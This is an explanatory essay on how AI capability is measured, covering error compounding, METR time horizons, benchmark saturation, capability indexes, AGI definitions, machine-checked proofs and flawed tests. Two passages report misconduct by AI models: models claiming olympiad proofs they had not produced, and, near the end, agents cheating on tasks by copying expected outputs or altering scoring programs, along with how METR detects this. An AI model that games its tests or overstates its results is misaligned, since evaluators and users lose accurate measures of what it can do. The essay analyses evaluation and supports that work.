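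The newer models gave more right answers overall, but the title calls them less reliable because users could not tell where the mistakes would be. The paper also measures difficulty by human standards. An anagram of a short word is easy for a person, who sees the letters, but may be awkward for a model that receives a few tokens. Some apparent failures on easy questions are therefore failures on questions that are hard for the model, and overlooking this is one of the biases that Millière and Rathkopf warn about.

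The newest models in the main comparison date from 2023. Bojie Li's tests of the smallest versions of GPT-5 show that the trend towards fewer refusals has not continued everywhere. But the unevenness has persisted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the systems' abilities "jagged".

A mistake on an easy task is weaker evidence about a model's capability than about a person's. But for someone deciding whether to use the model unsupervised, easy mistakes are more worrying than hard ones, because people rarely think to check the easy parts.

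### How small errors add up

Marcus's complaint that the models are unreliable can be turned into an argument about capability itself. Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, then:

probability of completing n steps without a mistake = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
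|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time seems excellent in conversation but would fail most 100-step jobs. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used this calculation to argue that systems that write one token after another cannot stay accurate over long outputs. More hopefully, the table also shows that cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which looks like a minor improvement in single answers, raises the success rate on a 100-step job from 37% to 90%.

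Real mistakes do not have to be independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on four out of five 100-step jobs and gets 5% of the steps wrong on the fifth. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 80% of the jobs, because all its mistakes are in the other 20%.

The stronger reply is that a model can correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%, even if the model makes just as many errors at first. But if it also spoils one correct step in 1,000 while looking for errors, the success rate falls to about 82%.

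Models have more opportunities to notice mistakes when they can act and see the results. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts to the feedback. A model can detect an error in its code when the program crashes, but it gets no such signal when it writes a false date in an essay. The model's own judgement is less dependable than a crash. GPT-4o recognised the word that did not rhyme, but when Marcus asked it about its faulty stage pictures, it misdescribed them.

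Uncorrected mistakes can also cause more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long but simple task and the plan and knowledge they needed to do it. The models became more likely to make errors when their input included their own earlier errors. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before each answer largely fixed it.

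Whether a model's error rate limits what it can do depends on the work and on what catches the errors. A 1% error rate per step can rule out a job of 100 unchecked steps, however well the model understands each one. The same rate may be harmless when the model writes a program that has thorough tests. Researchers can measure how long a task a model can finish instead of guessing at these rates.

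## Which measurements still separate more capable models from less capable ones

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can finish. GPT-4 already wrote fluent English when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but METR's figure for it is only about 3.5 minutes. The figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, is at least 16 hours. Over roughly the same period, the top score on an index of many tests by the research organisation Epoch AI rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A reader comparing a paragraph by GPT-4 with one by either newer model would see little of this difference.

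### The length of a finished task

The minutes and hours are the time a person needs, not the time the model takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

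probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the model's 50% time horizon, because the formula gives exactly one half when t equals h. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

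| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks twice as good as GPT-5.2 at 50% reliability and about the same at 80%, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the two models with confidence at either level. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to measure the model accurately, and it had begun to run out of tasks that the leading models fail. METR now warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it had been using.

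Comparisons across several years are much more reliable. The time horizon has grown from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, or about eight doublings, which is far more than the noise in any one estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

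Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in the easier range.

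A 50% horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures were therefore repeatable, unlike some of GPT-3's wrong answers, which disappeared when a setting was changed.

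METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in task length mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. We would expect this if small errors add up over a long task. A reader cannot see this improvement in one short answer.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a freelancer than for an employee who knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The trends were similar, but the horizons were very different, so a 16-hour horizon in software can't be used to infer the horizon in law or medicine.

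### Tests that wear out

METR had to find longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models, and the same happens to most tests of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a test usually saturates within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score close to the maximum. For example, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models now score above 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and introduces a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, in response.

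Near the top of a test, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score, and the same is now true of fluency. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates the effect on test scores with a simplified model that uses the scale of Epoch's index. In that model, one score gives an ability estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would give an estimate of 176, give or take 4, which is about five times less precise.

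The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by joining old and new tests into a single scale. Epoch AI uses scores from 41 of them. For each test, a curve gives the score it expects from a model with a certain capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Here are two invented tests, with difficulties of 125 and 165 and s set to 0.1:

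| Model's ECI | Expected score on the easier test | Expected score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 52% | 2% |
| 150 | 92% | 18% |
| 167 | 99% | 55% |

The easier test clearly separates the first two models but hardly separates the second from the third. The harder test does the reverse. To put both tests on one scale, Epoch needs scores from models tested on both. Suppose a 2024 model scored 90% on the easier test and 15% on the harder one. Then a new model that scores 55% on the harder test must be far ahead of an old model that scored 50% on the easier one, even if nobody gave those two models the same test.

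A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so each new score can shift the estimates slightly. The units have no meaning outside the scale. A rise from 125.8 to 167 does not mean a model is a third more capable, just as water at 40°C is not twice as hot as water at 20°C.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to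 avoid helping competitors.

Prediction loss may also become a public measure again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reports in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI has published how its models' pretraining loss has improved, and has called on other developers to do the same.

### One ability or many

An index that gives each model one number is useful only if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others. Psychologists have studied whether the same is true of people since Spearman's work on school subjects. They look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests.

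To find one for language models, researchers put the models in rows and the tests in columns, then calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. A program next looks for one general score per model that would explain these correlations. The correlation between a test and the general score is the test's loading. If two tests have nothing in common except the general factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. With invented loadings of 0.9 for a law test and 0.8 for a coding test:

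correlation between law and coding = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, here 81% for law and 64% for coding. The average share across all the tests shows how well one number can summarize the whole table.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively with each other, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. A mathematics test was the most strongly related to this factor, with a loading of 0.96.

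Their table also allows a rough comparison of fluency and reasoning. HellaSwag, one of its 12 tests, asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with several steps. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the other, with a correlation of 0.58, but the median scores in early 2024 were 82% on HellaSwag and only 9% on GSM8K.

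The general factor is probably weaker than 66% suggests. All 12 tests were verbal, nine came wholly or partly from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac concede that this similarity may have inflated the result. A single factor also did not fit the data well enough, so they added a second for knowledge and reading, along with some links between similar tests. They called their finding "artificial general ability" and avoided the term AGI.

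Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied a related method to about 100 public models and found that one dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. They also suggested that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. That would explain a general factor even if the models have no single underlying faculty. A developer with more computation and better data improves its models at almost everything, so the scores rise together.

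Both studies included very weak models, which strengthen the correlations because they do badly on everything. The leading models differ less, and more often in what they specialise in. When Greg Burnham analysed Epoch's data in late 2025, the largest dimension again looked like general capability. He jokingly named the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. They were good at tasks that require many actions, but worse at mathematics and interpreting images than their general capability would suggest.

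The single scale doesn't work when people are added to it. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but close to chance on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. One number can't place people above the models on one test and below them on the other, so the analysis uses four. A single-number index can therefore rank models against each other without showing how close any of them is to human ability.

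### Whether general AI has already arrived

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure that distance in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI with the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Using the same psychological theory of human abilities as Ilić and Gignac, they divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. Four of the ten show how uneven the progress was:

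| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 already had more than half the marks for reading and writing when it had none for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, yet it could not keep learning from one conversation to the next, as any new employee does. Its total score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, because counting each ability as 10% of the total is a choice. Any one of those abilities could be the hardest to build or essential to a job.

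Four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes this passage from their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The group consists of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, Leon Bergen, and three of the four are at the University of California, San Diego. They do not require a generally intelligent system to surpass people, and they consider many features of human thought inessential.

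Chen and colleagues judge AI systems as people judge each other, by increasingly demanding evidence. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes three levels of this evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two levels.

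The excerpt in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) begins with GPT-4.5's 73% score in the Turing test and says readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts. This evidence from prose is the weakest part of the article's case, because GPT-4.5's score depended heavily on its persona. The article's second level of evidence, which includes olympiad problems, is much stronger, because a weak system that writes well cannot solve them.

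The disagreement is mostly about which missing abilities matter. Someone who follows Hendrycks can accept every result that Chen and colleagues cite and still deny that a system without lasting memory is general. Chen and colleagues can reply that a person who could form no new memories would still be intelligent. That is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but an employer would still care about the missing memory. Ilić and Gignac mention a third usage, in which "general" means only that abilities rise and fall together. In that sense even a weak model can be general, just as people don't need a certain IQ to have general intelligence.

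Newer models remain uneven. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as able to solve extremely hard problems but very bad at working out what the user wants. His description summarizes his own and other users' impressions, not a measurement. But understanding requests is part of almost every job, and few of the tests in an index measure it.

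### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof can be well written and still wrong, and experts can show exactly where it fails. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before the solutions could enter any training data. Experts graded the full proofs. Nearly all the models scored below 5%, although they consistently claimed to have solved the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, scored about 25%. When models graded the proofs instead, they gave scores up to 20 times too high.

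Many of these models did well in competitions that ask only for a final number. Training on such problems rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. So the models had learned to find answers and to write in the style of a proof, but not to prove things reliably.

Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote ordinary prose proofs within the contest's time limits. The contest's markers graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. A reader without mathematical training would probably have noticed no difference between the March proofs and the July proofs.

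Expert marking becomes impractical when there is too much to read. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only some came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians cannot judge which of the unchecked manuscripts to trust by how convincing the prose is.

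A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, is about the distribution of the prime numbers and is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge did not release a paper, and the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code with almost no prose.

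Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. The kernel does not check whether the theorem states what its author intended. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include all odd numbers. The proof would be easy and valid, but it would not establish the claim for actual primes.

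The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in it.

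unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 modules and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz.

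A valid proof of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years is far stronger evidence of capability than a polished manuscript, because a weak model can imitate the style of a proof but cannot produce a valid one for such a problem. The same issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, so a system can be much better at mathematics than at prose.

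The proof doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. But he is an expert who chose the problem and worked with Claude for months. He also works for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, since the kernel checks it the same way whoever wrote it.

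A checker also makes a low success rate tolerable, because a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes. The result then shows what the system can achieve with a checker and a lot of computation, but not how often a single answer from it is right.

### Work that only an expert can judge

Most work can't be checked by a program the way a formal proof can. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies of AI agents doing open-ended research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

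In both cases, the agents could build and run the experiments but did not produce research that people who knew the subject would accept. A test of programming alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of their research ability. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research.

METR found the same divide when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring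 philosophical arguments.

Training partly explains the gap, because models are easiest to train and test on answers that a program can check. An index built from such tests will tend to rise faster than models' ability to do work that needs judgement.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between METR's measurements and ordinary work is already large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on those measurements with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam has shown that METR's hours should not be read as hours of ordinary work, but METR's time horizons may still rank models correctly, since a stronger model can be ahead on both kinds of task by different amounts.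 He also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less.

### How good tests go wrong

A test can still separate models for reasons other than capability. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the most widely quoted coding test. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a flawless programmer could have lost up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A higher score near the top of the ranking could therefore reflect better programming or better recall of the expected answers.

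Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the test's makers measured it at 62.7% with their standard software, which works the same way for every developer's model, and at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard score is better for comparing models, provided the others were also tested with the standard software, and the higher score is better for judging what a customer with the same OpenAI features could do.

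Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and replaced the software that runs them, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A fair comparison therefore requires testing both models on the same version of the test.

Finally, a capable model may cheat. In a programming task, for example, it might copy the expected output from a file or change the program that keeps the score. A model that solves 10 of 20 long tasks honestly and passes 4 others by cheating has a success rate of 50% if the cheating counts as failure, 70% if nobody notices it, and 62.5% if the testers leave those four tasks out. None of these rates is clearly the model's true ability, because the model might have solved some of the four honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

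METR uses other models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. Even so, after GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in June 2026, METR did not consider its estimates for that model robust. Cheating can also be evidence of capability, since finding a weakness in a scoring program can take considerable skill.
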